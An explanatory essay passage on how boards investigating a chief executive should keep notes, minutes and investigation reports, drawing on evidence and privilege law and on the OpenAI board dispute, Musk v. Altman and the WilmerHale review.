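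Notes can also support a witness accused of recently inventing a story, because an earlier consistent statement is then admissible. Until recently, an earlier *inconsistent* statement counted as proof of what it asserted only if the witness had made it under oath. Otherwise, lawyers could use it only to attack the witness's credibility. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective 1 December, that removes the oath requirement. If a witness tells a committee that the chief executive lied and then denies it at trial, the jury may now treat the first account as proof that the chief executive lied. Accurate interview notes are therefore more important, because someone must still prove what the witness said.

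### Notes written to build a case

On the night of 25 December 1940, a train accident at a crossing in Massachusetts injured a man and killed his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude it.

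Justice Douglas contrasted accident reports with payrolls and bills of lading, which a railroad needs to run its business. He wrote that accident reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If routine were enough to make a record admissible, any company could set up a system for recording its own version of events and avoid cross-examination. The Second Circuit, in *Hoffman v. Palmer*, had put more emphasis on the writer's motive, quoting an old shipping case on self-serving accounts of storms, in which "the waves are almost always mountain high". *Palmer* interpreted a 1936 statute that the present rule has replaced, but judges can still consider motive when deciding whether a record is trustworthy.

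Sutskever's memo resembles the engineer's statement. He wrote it because the directors had asked for supporting evidence, and by then he already thought they should dismiss Altman. A court would be unlikely to accept the memo as a business record. The messages in its screenshots are different because people wrote them while running the company. An investigator should use such a memo mainly as a guide to the original messages.

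Notes by an employee who already distrusts an executive are harder to classify. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of a meeting described in Dario Amodei's notes. Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying so. Altman told the magazine he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused them only of "political behavior". Amodei may have been building a case by then, but an investigator could check his notes because they identify a specific claim and another witness. Notes also deserve more trust if they include facts that hurt the writer's own side.

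### Greg Brockman's journal

The private journal of OpenAI's president became one of the most discussed exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, called it the single most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI's founders had deceived him. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial.

In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to that and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him in the end. These words are unusually good evidence of what Brockman was thinking because he wrote them for himself and they hurt his own side.

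But the journal entries have more than one plausible meaning. The sentence about a lie could be an admission, or Brockman's warning to himself not to make a promise he might break. The order of events matters too. In another entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Brockman wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Roytburg dated it to September, before the November meeting. Both could be right if Brockman had also given Musk an earlier assurance. The jury did not have to interpret the journal, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

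Private notes are valuable to a board mainly because they may show what an executive knew when making a statement, which is usually the hardest part to prove. A committee can search the company's systems for them. It normally has no right to a notebook at the executive's home, but it can ask for relevant pages and record a refusal.

### Preserving messages and the cost of losing them

Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence *spoliation*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained in *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022) that it includes failing to preserve relevant evidence once a duty to preserve has arisen. The duty generally begins when a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. Directors who receive a serious complaint about a chief executive should assume the duty has begun, since the executive, the complainant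 or a shareholder might sue. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not started.

The usual response is a litigation hold, an instruction to keep anything that may become evidence. The general counsel normally issues it, but if that person reports to the accused executive, the committee's lawyers should do so. They should first have the IT department copy the most important accounts and switch off automatic deletion. The notice does not need to reveal the accusation:

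> Please keep all messages, notes and documents since 1 January about model releases and what the board was told about them. This includes anything on personal phones, in private email or in messaging apps. Turn off any setting that deletes messages automatically.

Directors should receive it too. Outside directors often use private email accounts, which the company cannot preserve for them.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers the loss of electronic messages in federal cases. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the messages, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The judge may go further only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. In that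 case, the judge may presume that the messages were unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Before Rule 37(e) changed in 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed juries to infer that evidence lost through negligence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. The change covers electronic information but not physical evidence, such as a paper notebook (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015). According to the committee note reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the drafters were responding partly to companies that spent too much on keeping everything because they feared severe sanctions.

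Delaware's Court of Chancery is stricter, because its version of the rule also allows the severe measures when someone lost the messages recklessly. A director who leaves disappearing messages on after receiving a hold notice therefore takes a bigger risk there, even without meaning to hide anything. Accusations of lost or destroyed messages are common in business disputes between AI companies. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI accused Musk's company xAI of using messaging apps to destroy evidence (MacTech, 2026).

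Sutskever's memo about Altman survived even though he sent it by disappearing email, so nobody had to decide whether to sanction its loss. If it had vanished, a federal judge might have doubted that Sutskever had a duty to preserve it for Musk, who had not yet sued. Because Sutskever feared leaks, it would also have been hard to prove that he meant to deprive anyone of evidence in a lawsuit.

The separate memo about Brockman was harder to obtain. Musk's lawyers first learned that copies existed when they questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and his lawyer said she believed "various lawyers" had one. Later that month, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce it. He reasoned that the public had known only that the memo was self-deleting, so Musk's side "had no basis to know that it was available", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman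 memo,' US judge says* (2025).

Musk then asked for contempt proceedings against Sutskever. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, but he then set one of 5 November, according to the technology news site CTech. On 31 October, MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had upheld the original order, so the memo had to be produced even though it had been sent by a disappearing link. She noted that the board had reviewed the memo before dismissing Altman.

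The safer way to prevent leaks is to give a few named people access to a file that nobody can forward and that records who has opened it. The committee's lawyers can keep the original. This protects a sensitive complaint about as well as a disappearing link does, and the board still has a copy.

### What a board has to write down

Delaware corporation law requires one of a company's officers to record the proceedings of directors' meetings, but it does not specify how much detail to include. California requires nonprofit public benefit corporations formed there to keep minutes of board and committee meetings. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's looser rule is more relevant to it.

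Most large charities must file Form 990, a public federal tax form, each year, which puts some pressure on them to keep timely records. The charity must state on the form whether it "contemporaneously" documented the meetings and written actions of its board and of each committee that can act for the board. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counts a record as contemporaneous if the organization completes it by the next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later. Lacking such records does not in itself break tax law, but a charity that answers no must explain its practice, and the answer will invite questions from regulators and donors. A charity can truthfully answer yes even if its minutes are uninformative.

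The rules on executive pay are more specific. If a public charity overpays a senior insider, the IRS can tax the recipient and any manager who knowingly approved the payment. Under Treasury Regulation 53.4958-6, the IRS presumes that the pay was reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable pay, and recorded their reasons at the time. The record must include:

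- the terms and the date of approval
- who was present for the debate and who voted
- the comparison data and how the board obtained it
- what any member with a conflict of interest did.

The deadline is again the next meeting or 60 days, whichever is later. The board must then review the record and approve it as accurate within a reasonable time. The IRS can rebut the presumption with good enough evidence. The rule could matter if a charity's board agrees to pay severance to a chief executive who leaves at the end of an inquiry. It does not generally apply to pay at an ordinary company, but the four items would make a good record there too.

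### Did a director vote no or abstain?

At a minimum, minutes need to record votes accurately. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit board considered creating the for-profit company that investors would later fund. Holden Karnofsky, a director and the husband of Daniela Amodei, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. *The New Yorker* reported that, according to notes made at the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board reportedly warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent.

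OpenAI disputes this. It told the magazine that several employees remembered Karnofsky abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. But the minutes can't be used to prove their own accuracy, and the employees were recalling a vote from about seven years earlier. The notes could be better evidence, depending on who wrote them and when. Karnofsky has a family connection to the Amodeis, who later founded a rival, but they did not leave OpenAI until 2020, so the connection is a weaker reason for doubt than it looks.

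An investigator could look for earlier drafts of the minutes and for emails about them, and could also check whether Karnofsky saw and approved the final version. If he approved it without complaint, the case that he abstained would be much stronger. If a draft recorded a no vote and someone changed it after the lawyer's remark, the board would have a serious problem, whatever the merits of the plan.

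A director can prevent this kind of dispute by emailing the chair and the secretary the same day to say, "I voted against the resolution because I think the valuation is too low." The director should also read the draft minutes before approving them. Lawyers may suggest clearer or more neutral wording, but they should never change a recorded vote.

### A poor minute and a good one

Suppose the board of an AI company meets on 12 March to decide whether to release a new model. The chief executive, Marsh, assures the directors that testing is complete. One of them, Novak, asks about objections and votes no because she has not seen a report on the model's ability to assist cyberattacks. A poor minute might read:

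> The Board received an update on the new model. After robust discussion, the Board was satisfied that management had followed appropriate safety procedures, and approved the release.

A good one is longer but still fits in a short paragraph:

> Mr. Marsh said that the safety team had completed every test the release policy requires. Ms. Novak asked whether anyone on the team had objected to the release. Mr. Marsh said that nobody had. The directors had received the test summary dated 10 March (Attachment B) but not the full cyber report, which Mr. Marsh agreed to send by 16 March. The Board approved the release by four votes to one. Ms. Novak voted against because she wanted to read the report first.

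In May the board learns that two engineers objected in writing on 8 March. With the poor minute, investigators would have to ask five directors what they remembered, and Marsh could say that nobody had asked him about objections. The good minute records a specific answer that they could compare with the engineers' messages, though they would still need to find out whether Marsh had seen those messages.

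The good minute would also protect Marsh if he had been candid. If he had told the directors about the two engineers, the minute would include that, and no director could later credibly claim that he had misled them. It leaves out who sounded nervous and what people guessed about each other's motives, because those details would embarrass people without helping an investigator.

The person who writes the minutes often reports to the chief executive, so the chair should send every director a draft within about a week and keep any corrections. When directors meet without the executive, one of them or an outside lawyer should take the minutes. Many companies discard handwritten notes once the board has approved the minutes, which is reasonable if they do it consistently and no legal hold is in force.

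### What shareholders can demand

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Before 2025, courts sometimes let them see emails if formal board records were not enough, as Perkins Coie (2025) explains. An amendment that took effect that March limited "books and records" to nine categories, which Cooley (2025) lists:

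| Subject | Records a shareholder can seek |
|---|---|
| The company's rules | Charter; bylaws; certain agreements with shareholders |
| Shareholders | Minutes and written consents from the past three years; communications to shareholders generally from the past three years |
| The board | Minutes and records of actions by the board and its committees; materials they received in connection with those actions; directors' and officers' independence questionnaires |
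| Finances | Annual financial statements from the past three years |

The shareholder must describe the records with reasonable particularity and show that they are specifically related to the stated purpose. The company can redact irrelevant passages and impose reasonable confidentiality terms, according to Goodwin (2025). If shareholders of the invented AI company asked to inspect its records, they could probably get the minute and the test summary, but not Marsh's emails to the safety team.

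A company that has not kept minutes loses some of this protection, because the court can order it to produce the "functional equivalent" of missing minutes or annual financial statements. According to Reed Smith, the Court of Chancery's first decision on the amended law defined this as material that conveys "substantially the same information", alone or together with other documents. If board minutes are missing, that could plausibly mean directors' emails or private notes. A&O Shearman reported that the company in that case had refused to appear, so nobody argued for a narrower reading.

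Shareholders can also seek other specific records if they meet the heavier burden of proving a compelling need. In March 2026, in a case about Paramount Global, the Delaware Supreme Court addressed when press reports, often based on confidential sources, can help establish the credible basis shareholders need to investigate wrongdoing (McCarter & English). An investigative article about a chief executive could therefore help a shareholder obtain board minutes even if the article does not name its sources.

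Ronan Farrow suggested in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use section 220 to demand documents about disputed board briefings. Shareholders in private companies also have this right, although they sometimes waive it. It would not normally cover the nonprofit parent's records, which include the disputed minute of Karnofsky's vote.

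### Do full records invite leaks and lawsuits?

Many executives and lawyers prefer to write down as little as possible, and OpenAI's experience gives them some reason to. Brockman's private journal became a public exhibit. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce it in the copyright lawsuits against the company as well, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. Two months later, OpenAI had to give the copyright plaintiffs depositions from the Musk case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions from Musk*. A document can therefore cause trouble in a dispute its author never imagined. Directors who expect this may also stop asking awkward questions in meetings.

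The objection is persuasive against speculation, jokes and unguarded commentary in company messages, but much weaker against minutes. Keeping no minutes does not stop a lawsuit, because lawyers can still question everyone who attended, and what they remember may damage the company more than an accurate record would. Under the amended section 220, good minutes can also keep other documents private. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* argues that companies with thorough and consistent board records are best placed to benefit from the amendment. But once a lawsuit reaches discovery, the other side can usually demand relevant emails however good the minutes are.

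If a board is worried about leaks, it is better to restrict access to its records than to write less down. Directors can read sensitive papers in a secure system and return any printed copies, and the minutes can refer to a confidential attachment without repeating its contents. The company can delete routine messages on a written schedule, say after a year, as long as someone is clearly responsible for suspending deletion when a complaint arrives. That person should not report to the executive whose messages the board may need.

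## Privilege and the form of the report: oral or written, private or public

Boards are often most reluctant to put the investigators' findings in writing. A written report can leak, and a court may order the company to give it to a plaintiff. Some lawyers therefore recommend an oral briefing. But the law lets a company keep much of an investigation private, whether or not anyone writes it down.

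### What the law keeps private

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material, such as interview notes and draft reports, that lawyers or their clients prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order a company to hand over factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Courts rarely order anyone to disclose a lawyer's opinions or strategy.

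The US Supreme Court applied both rules in *Upjohn*. The company had told the tax authorities whom its lawyers had questioned, and officials had interviewed about 25 of those people. The officials also wanted the lawyers' questionnaires and notes. The court accepted that getting these documents would be more convenient for the officials, but held that convenience did not outweigh the privilege. It added that the government would need an unusually strong reason to see notes of what witnesses had said, because such notes reveal what the lawyer thought was important.

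Neither rule hides the underlying facts, so an email containing a false test result does not become privileged when an investigator collects it.

An inquiry into a chief executive's honesty is partly a management matter, so a court might doubt that its purpose was legal advice. *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) reduces that risk. Harry Barko, a former KBR employee, alleged that the company had defrauded the government through inflated costs and kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq, and asked for the records of its internal investigation. A trial judge ordered KBR to produce them because regulations and company policy had required the investigation anyway. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed, holding that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation.

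Some courts are stricter. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, looks for the primary purpose of a communication, and in 2021 it left open whether to adopt the wording from *Kellogg*. A board that wants the privilege should therefore do more than write "privileged" at the top of a document. Its resolution should state which legal questions it needs answered, such as whether the company must correct something it told investors.

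Shareholders can sometimes overcome the privilege by showing good cause. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that Wal-Mart give a shareholder privileged documents about its handling of alleged bribery in Mexico. Privilege therefore gives a report on a chief executive strong but incomplete protection.

### How a company loses the protection

A company usually waives attorney-client privilege by sharing the protected material with outsiders. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because disclosure normally waives it only if the material goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. But a regulator can count as an adversary even while the company is cooperating with it.

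Before *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), the law firm Morgan Lewis had investigated accounting errors at General Cable, a wire and cable manufacturer. It gave SEC staff what lawyers call "oral downloads" of its witness interviews, describing them without handing over the notes. The SEC later sued some of the company's former executives, who asked for the notes. Jonathan Goodman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, found little difference between giving the SEC the notes and telling it what was in them, and he ordered the firm to produce its notes and memos of those interviews. He ruled that the firm had not waived protection by sharing material with the company's auditor, because the auditor was not an adversary.

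The order does not bind other judges, but speaking instead of writing does not reliably avoid waiver. A committee can help a regulator more safely by handing over original documents and explaining the facts without recounting what each witness told the committee's lawyers.

Courts disagree about whether a company keeps work-product protection when it shares an investigation with a regulator under a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers for McKesson HBOC, a healthcare company, investigated accounting fraud and shared their work with federal authorities under such an agreement. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in 2002 that the company had kept its protection, but a California appeals court ruled the opposite in 2004. A Delaware company with offices in San Francisco could plausibly face either ruling.

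In *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, Delaware's chief justice, Seitz (2025), discussed two earlier cases in which a company lost the privilege without handing over a report. In one of them, *Ryan v. Gifford*, a special committee at Maxim, a chipmaker, presented its findings orally to the full board in January 2007. Its precautions included telling people to turn in their notes at the end. But the accused directors attended in their personal capacity, with their own lawyers, so the Court of Chancery found that the committee had waived the privilege. A committee investigating a chief executive should give its legal advice only to the independent directors and send the executive the factual allegations separately.

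In the other case, *Tackett v. State Farm*, an insurer defended its delay in paying a customer by describing how it had handled the claim, and that description depended on what its lawyers had told it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the insurer had waived the privilege. An AI company that argues in court that a law firm cleared its chief executive could likewise have to disclose much more of what the firm told it.

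Federal evidence rules limit the damage when a company discloses part of its protected material in a federal case or to a federal agency. The company must then disclose the rest only if it waived protection intentionally, the undisclosed material is about the same subject, and fairness requires considering the two together.

### Oracle's interview notes

The 2025 Oracle case, which is separate from the 2003 case about insider trading, involved an alleged lack of candor. In 2016, Oracle bought NetSuite, another software company, for $109 a share. Larry Ellison was a co-founder and major shareholder of both companies. The shareholders who sued alleged that he forced Oracle to overpay, and that he and Safra Catz, one of Oracle's two chief executives, kept important facts from the directors who negotiated the deal.

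Oracle formed a special litigation committee in May 2018 to investigate the claims in a shareholder suit. The committee investigated for more than a year and tried to settle the case, then let the shareholders continue the suit themselves. The shareholders demanded almost everything the committee had gathered. The Court of Chancery gave them the documents the committee had relied on but let it withhold protected material, including its interview memos and a draft report. The shareholders lost after a ten-day trial and appealed, partly over the memos.

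The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the shareholders in January 2025. They had argued that the special litigation committee (SLC) should have to justify its secrecy under the *Zapata* test. The court declined to extend the test, which applies when an SLC wants to end a lawsuit, because this SLC had let the suit go ahead. The shareholders also argued that the SLC had revealed the memos' contents during mediation with Ellison and Catz. The court found no evidence that the SLC had disclosed the memos, and held that relying on their contents in confidential mediation would not have waived protection anyway.

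The shareholders' best argument was that they needed the memos. In January 2016 Oracle's board had told its chief executives not to discuss price with NetSuite, and four days later Catz had dinner with NetSuite's chief executive. The memos might have contradicted her account of that conversation. Seitz called this "a closer call", but held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion. The shareholders already had most of the documents from the time and could question nearly all the witnesses under oath, while the interviews were probably unsworn. Using the memos could also have led to a dispute over whether they accurately recorded the witnesses' statements.

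Mark Hurd, Oracle's other chief executive, had died, so the shareholders could not question him. The memo of his interview may have been the best remaining record of what he remembered. The court did not decide whether his death justified disclosing the memo, because the shareholders had not properly raised that argument in the lower court.

The ruling gives boards considerable reassurance about keeping written interview notes. An SLC must expect shareholders to examine its work because it asks a court to end a suit. A committee deciding whether to trust a chief executive makes no such request, so it can keep full notes with a good chance that they will stay private, as long as it does not disclose them or rely on them in court.

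### The dispute over WilmerHale's oral briefings

OpenAI published only a short summary of the WilmerHale review, and the firm apparently never wrote a report. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that he and Andrew Marantz had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings". He said the summary was a press release of about 800 words, whereas the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom produced hundreds of published pages.

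The comparison is not entirely fair, because Enron and WorldCom were bankrupt and under criminal investigation when their reports came out, so they had less to lose from disclosure and more reason to cooperate. OpenAI was a growing company with employees and investors to keep. Farrow also said many legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a written report extraordinary, but he did not name them in the interview.

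Accounts also differ on which directors heard the findings. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", according to *The New Yorker* as quoted by thezvi. Farrow thought the statement was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

That is a real possibility, because the subject of a review would not normally attend its briefings and might know about them only secondhand. The denial also does not establish that nobody outside the two-person committee heard the findings, since Altman's claim would be false if even one later director had missed the briefings. But Farrow said that some directors thought "that briefing should have happened", which suggests that at least one person who should have heard the findings did not.

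Turnover on the board makes the question more important. The three directors OpenAI appointed in March 2024 became responsible for supervising Altman just as the inquiry ended, and others joined later. Summers left the board in November 2025, so Taylor is the only member of the committee still serving. A new director who wants to know what WilmerHale found about a particular statement has to rely on Taylor's memory or ask the firm. OpenAI could settle the dispute about attendance by publishing the date of each briefing and the names of the directors present, which would not reveal any legal advice.

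OpenAI has a reasonable legal defense for relying on an oral briefing. Delaware law does not require an internal investigation to produce a written report, and directors who can question the lawyers in person may understand the evidence better than they would from reading about it. An oral briefing also leaves no written report to leak. If the committee wanted only to decide whether Altman should stay, it could do so without a formal document.

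But the defense is weaker for a company that expected continuing questions about the decision. The privilege covers a written report to the committee just as it covers an oral one. WilmerHale's lawyers presumably took notes of dozens of interviews, so a court would have had documents to demand even without a report. The main practical advantage of the oral briefing was that no single document set out the findings, which was also its main drawback for anyone who later wanted to check them.

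Some directors told *The New Yorker* that doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation". A second set of investigators would ask witnesses about events from 2023 or earlier, and some witnesses might refuse to be interviewed again. thezvi went further and called the original investigation "mostly fake". That is too strong given how much evidence the firm collected, but OpenAI has published little that an outsider could use to refute it.

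### What OpenAI could tell the jury

In February 2026, Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the WilmerHale findings from the jury. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope or independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They also said jurors might rely on a prominent firm's reputation instead of judging the facts themselves.

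She granted the request in part on 25 March, in Pretrial Order No. 2 (US District Court for the Northern District of California). Witnesses could mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. She thought this harmless because it was "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organization would rely on legal advice. But defense witnesses could not cite an independent investigation by a prominent firm. The order also left no basis for admitting five exhibits: the board's draft resolutions, the press release announcing the results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati.

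She wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" about the investigation. In one, Musk's lawyers would have been entitled to ask who chose the firm, what the committee had told it to examine, which witnesses it believed and why. OpenAI would have had to either answer or assert privilege. Jurors could have spent days on the quality of a review of Altman's dismissal, when the case was about whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk.

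The judge treated other evidence similarly. She let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring, but did not let them say that neither office had objected, because nobody from either office would be there for Musk's lawyers to cross-examine. She excluded quotations from a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal because no witness had written it, but allowed questions to Toner about the *Economist* article Toner had written with McCauley. She also refused to hold a mini-trial on a Microsoft expert's family litigation.

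These rulings suggest that the judge was applying a general approach to secondhand conclusions and side issues, and had no special objection to WilmerHale. She did not decide whether the review was thorough or independent, or whether OpenAI had waived privilege, although Musk had complained of "selective privilege disclosures". Her order let witnesses mention that lawyers had been involved, so it was narrower than the headline of Atkins (2026), *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required both sides to tell their witnesses about such rulings, and allowed the judge to strike a witness's entire testimony for a breach.

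A full written report would probably not have changed the result. If OpenAI had offered it to prove what happened in 2023, it would have been hearsay, and it would have faced the same objection as the train engineer's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman* because it was prepared for a dispute. Publishing it could still have helped both sides find the witnesses and original messages behind each finding and try to use them in court.

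The ruling did put OpenAI at some disadvantage. Jurors heard Toner and McCauley explain why they had distrusted Altman, but did not hear that lawyers had later reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. A board should therefore not commission a report mainly to win a future trial. The report is more useful to the directors who have to decide what to do about the executive, and to employees and others affected by that decision.

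### Four ways to report the findings

The best form depends on who needs the findings and how they will use them. The table compares four options for reporting the same investigation.

| | Oral briefing | Privileged written report | Public summary | Full public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Depends on memory, and later directors cannot reread it | High, since directors can check each finding against its source | Depends on what the company leaves out | High, since witnesses can point out errors |
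| **Legal exposure** | Leaves no report to produce, but notes and other evidence remain | Low unless the company waives privilege or a court finds good cause | Moderate, especially if it cites lawyers' conclusions | Highest, since it gives people who might sue a guide to the evidence |
| **Fairness to the accused** | Poor if they never learn the exact findings | Good if they can answer the draft findings | Uneven, since vague wording can harm or help them | Good if it includes their answer, but an error does more damage |
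| **Witness safety** | Good if few people attend | Good with restricted access | Good if it omits identifying details | Weakest, even without names |
| **Public trust** | Very little | Little | Some, if it answers the main allegation | Most |

An oral briefing makes sense early in an inquiry, when the facts are changing and the committee needs to decide quickly whether to restrict the executive's duties. It is a poor final report because two directors can leave the same briefing with different ideas of what the lawyers found, and a director who was absent has no text to consult. Delaware directors have a right to inspect company records, but it is of little use if the findings were never written down.

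A privileged report solves those problems for the board but gives employees no more information than an oral briefing would. This may be fine for a minor complaint that few people know about. It works less well after a public dismissal, because staff will judge the executive from rumors and whatever each side tells the press.

Readers tend to infer more from public summaries than they contain, so this attractive way of being open is riskier than it seems. When OpenAI's summary appeared, Gerut wrote that it put to rest speculation that Altman had been "up to something nefarious", but the summary did not rule out that he had misled the directors. Other readers could just as easily take the lack of a finding on candor as a sign that OpenAI was hiding something, which would be unfair to Altman if the lawyers had cleared him.

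A full public report, like the one Stanford University released in 2023 about its president's research, gives readers the best chance to judge the evidence, but it also creates risks for the company. In 2017 several psychologists sued the American Psychological Association and a law firm for defamation over a report the association had published two years earlier. A company also can't take back a report once competitors and hostile lawyers have read it.

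For a serious allegation against the head of an AI company with a public mission, it is best to have a written factual report, published as fully as possible, and a separate privileged memo of legal advice. The board should decide this before interviews begin, because it affects what the lawyers can tell witnesses about confidentiality. For a narrower complaint that never became public, a short written report to the independent directors is usually enough.

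### Publishing the facts and keeping the advice private

General Motors published much of what its lawyers had found about a faulty ignition switch linked to many deaths, but kept the lawyers' interview notes private. The law firm Jenner & Block interviewed more than 200 people, and its report of over 300 pages became public in 2014. People suing GM demanded the notes, but Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, denied their request in 2015. He held that releasing the report had not waived protection for the notes, partly because GM was not using the report to support its case in court.

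The investment bank Kidder, Peabody had been less careful. It published a law firm's report on a trader's false profits and then repeatedly relied on the report in legal disputes. In 1996 another federal court in New York ordered Kidder to produce much of what witnesses had told the law firm. Neither ruling binds courts in California or Delaware, but together they suggest that a company should publish a factual report to inform people and then avoid using it as a legal defense.

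The easiest way to keep the factual report and the legal advice apart is to write them separately from the start. Removing the advice from a finished report is slower, and someone may miss a paragraph. The committee should issue the factual report in its own name and base it as far as possible on minutes, messages and other original records, without quoting the lawyers' interview notes. It can ask the executive for a written answer to each finding and explain that it may publish the answer.

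Consider again the invented chief executive, Marsh, who told directors on 12 March that nobody on the safety team had objected to a release. The factual report might say:

> Two engineers objected to the release in a message to Mr. Marsh on 8 March. He replied the same day. On 12 March he told the Board that nobody on the safety team had objected. This was false, and the Committee finds that he probably knew it. Mr. Marsh says that he considered the objections resolved. The Committee found no record that anyone had resolved them.

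The legal memo would cover different questions, such as whether the false statement was "cause" for dismissal under Marsh's contract, whether the company had repeated it to investors, and how likely he was to sue. Employees do not need those answers to understand what happened, and publishing them would help anyone negotiating with the company or suing it.

Some findings cannot be separated so neatly. If Marsh had given the false assurance privately to one engineer, the only evidence might be the engineer's interview, and publishing the finding would identify her. The committee should then ask the engineer whether she would give a separate statement for publication. If she refuses, it can put the detail in a confidential annex for the independent directors and tell readers that it has left out a finding to protect a witness. It should not publish a vaguer version that makes the executive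 look innocent, or guilty of something else.

### Who controls what the public sees

A company that publishes its own investigators' report can still remove whatever embarrasses it. AI developers face the same problem when they let outsiders assess their models, and in late 2026 two developers agreed on terms that boards could adapt.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish its own risk assessments of the company. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR's team access similar to an employee's but kept the right to require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced comparable terms for its four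 outside assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The first results under Anthropic's terms were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

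However, METR had negotiated a useful safeguard, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew where the gaps were, although they still had to take much of the analysis on trust, particularly since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

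A board could put a similar clause in its agreement with an investigator:

> The Company may remove legal advice, trade secrets and details that could identify a witness from the published report, but it may not change a finding. The investigator may state publicly that the Company removed material, describe it in general terms, and say whether any finding depends on it.

The comparison is limited because METR is not Anthropic's lawyer, whereas a law firm must keep its client's secrets. A board that hires a law firm would therefore have to consent to these disclosures in advance. It could instead ask a retired judge to write the factual report and leave the legal advice to the firm. The investigator would also have to describe the removed material carefully, because even a description such as "a conversation with a member of the legal department" could identify a witness at a small company.

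Such a clause would have let WilmerHale tell the public whether OpenAI's summary left out a finding on Altman's candor, without revealing the finding itself.

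## Deciding what to do with the findings

However much of a report a board publishes, the directors still have to act on it. They often do this in a single vote on whether the executive should stay, which runs together three questions:

1. What happened?
2. Did it break a duty or a policy?
3. Can the board still rely on this person?

The committee answers the factual question from documents and witnesses. Lawyers can help most with questions about duties and policies, because they know what the contract, the company's rules and the case law require. Deciding whether to rely on the executive means predicting future conduct. The directors have to make that prediction themselves, because they will depend on the executive's word.

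Marsh, the hypothetical chief executive from earlier, told directors that nobody on the safety team had objected to a release. The committee found that this was false and that he probably knew it. He probably also breached his duty to the board, because Novak had asked about objections just before the vote. Directors could still disagree about whether to keep him. Some would settle for closer checks if he had corrected himself a week later and had a long record of accurate reports. Few would accept that if he had told investigators that nobody asked him about objections, when the minutes show that Novak did.

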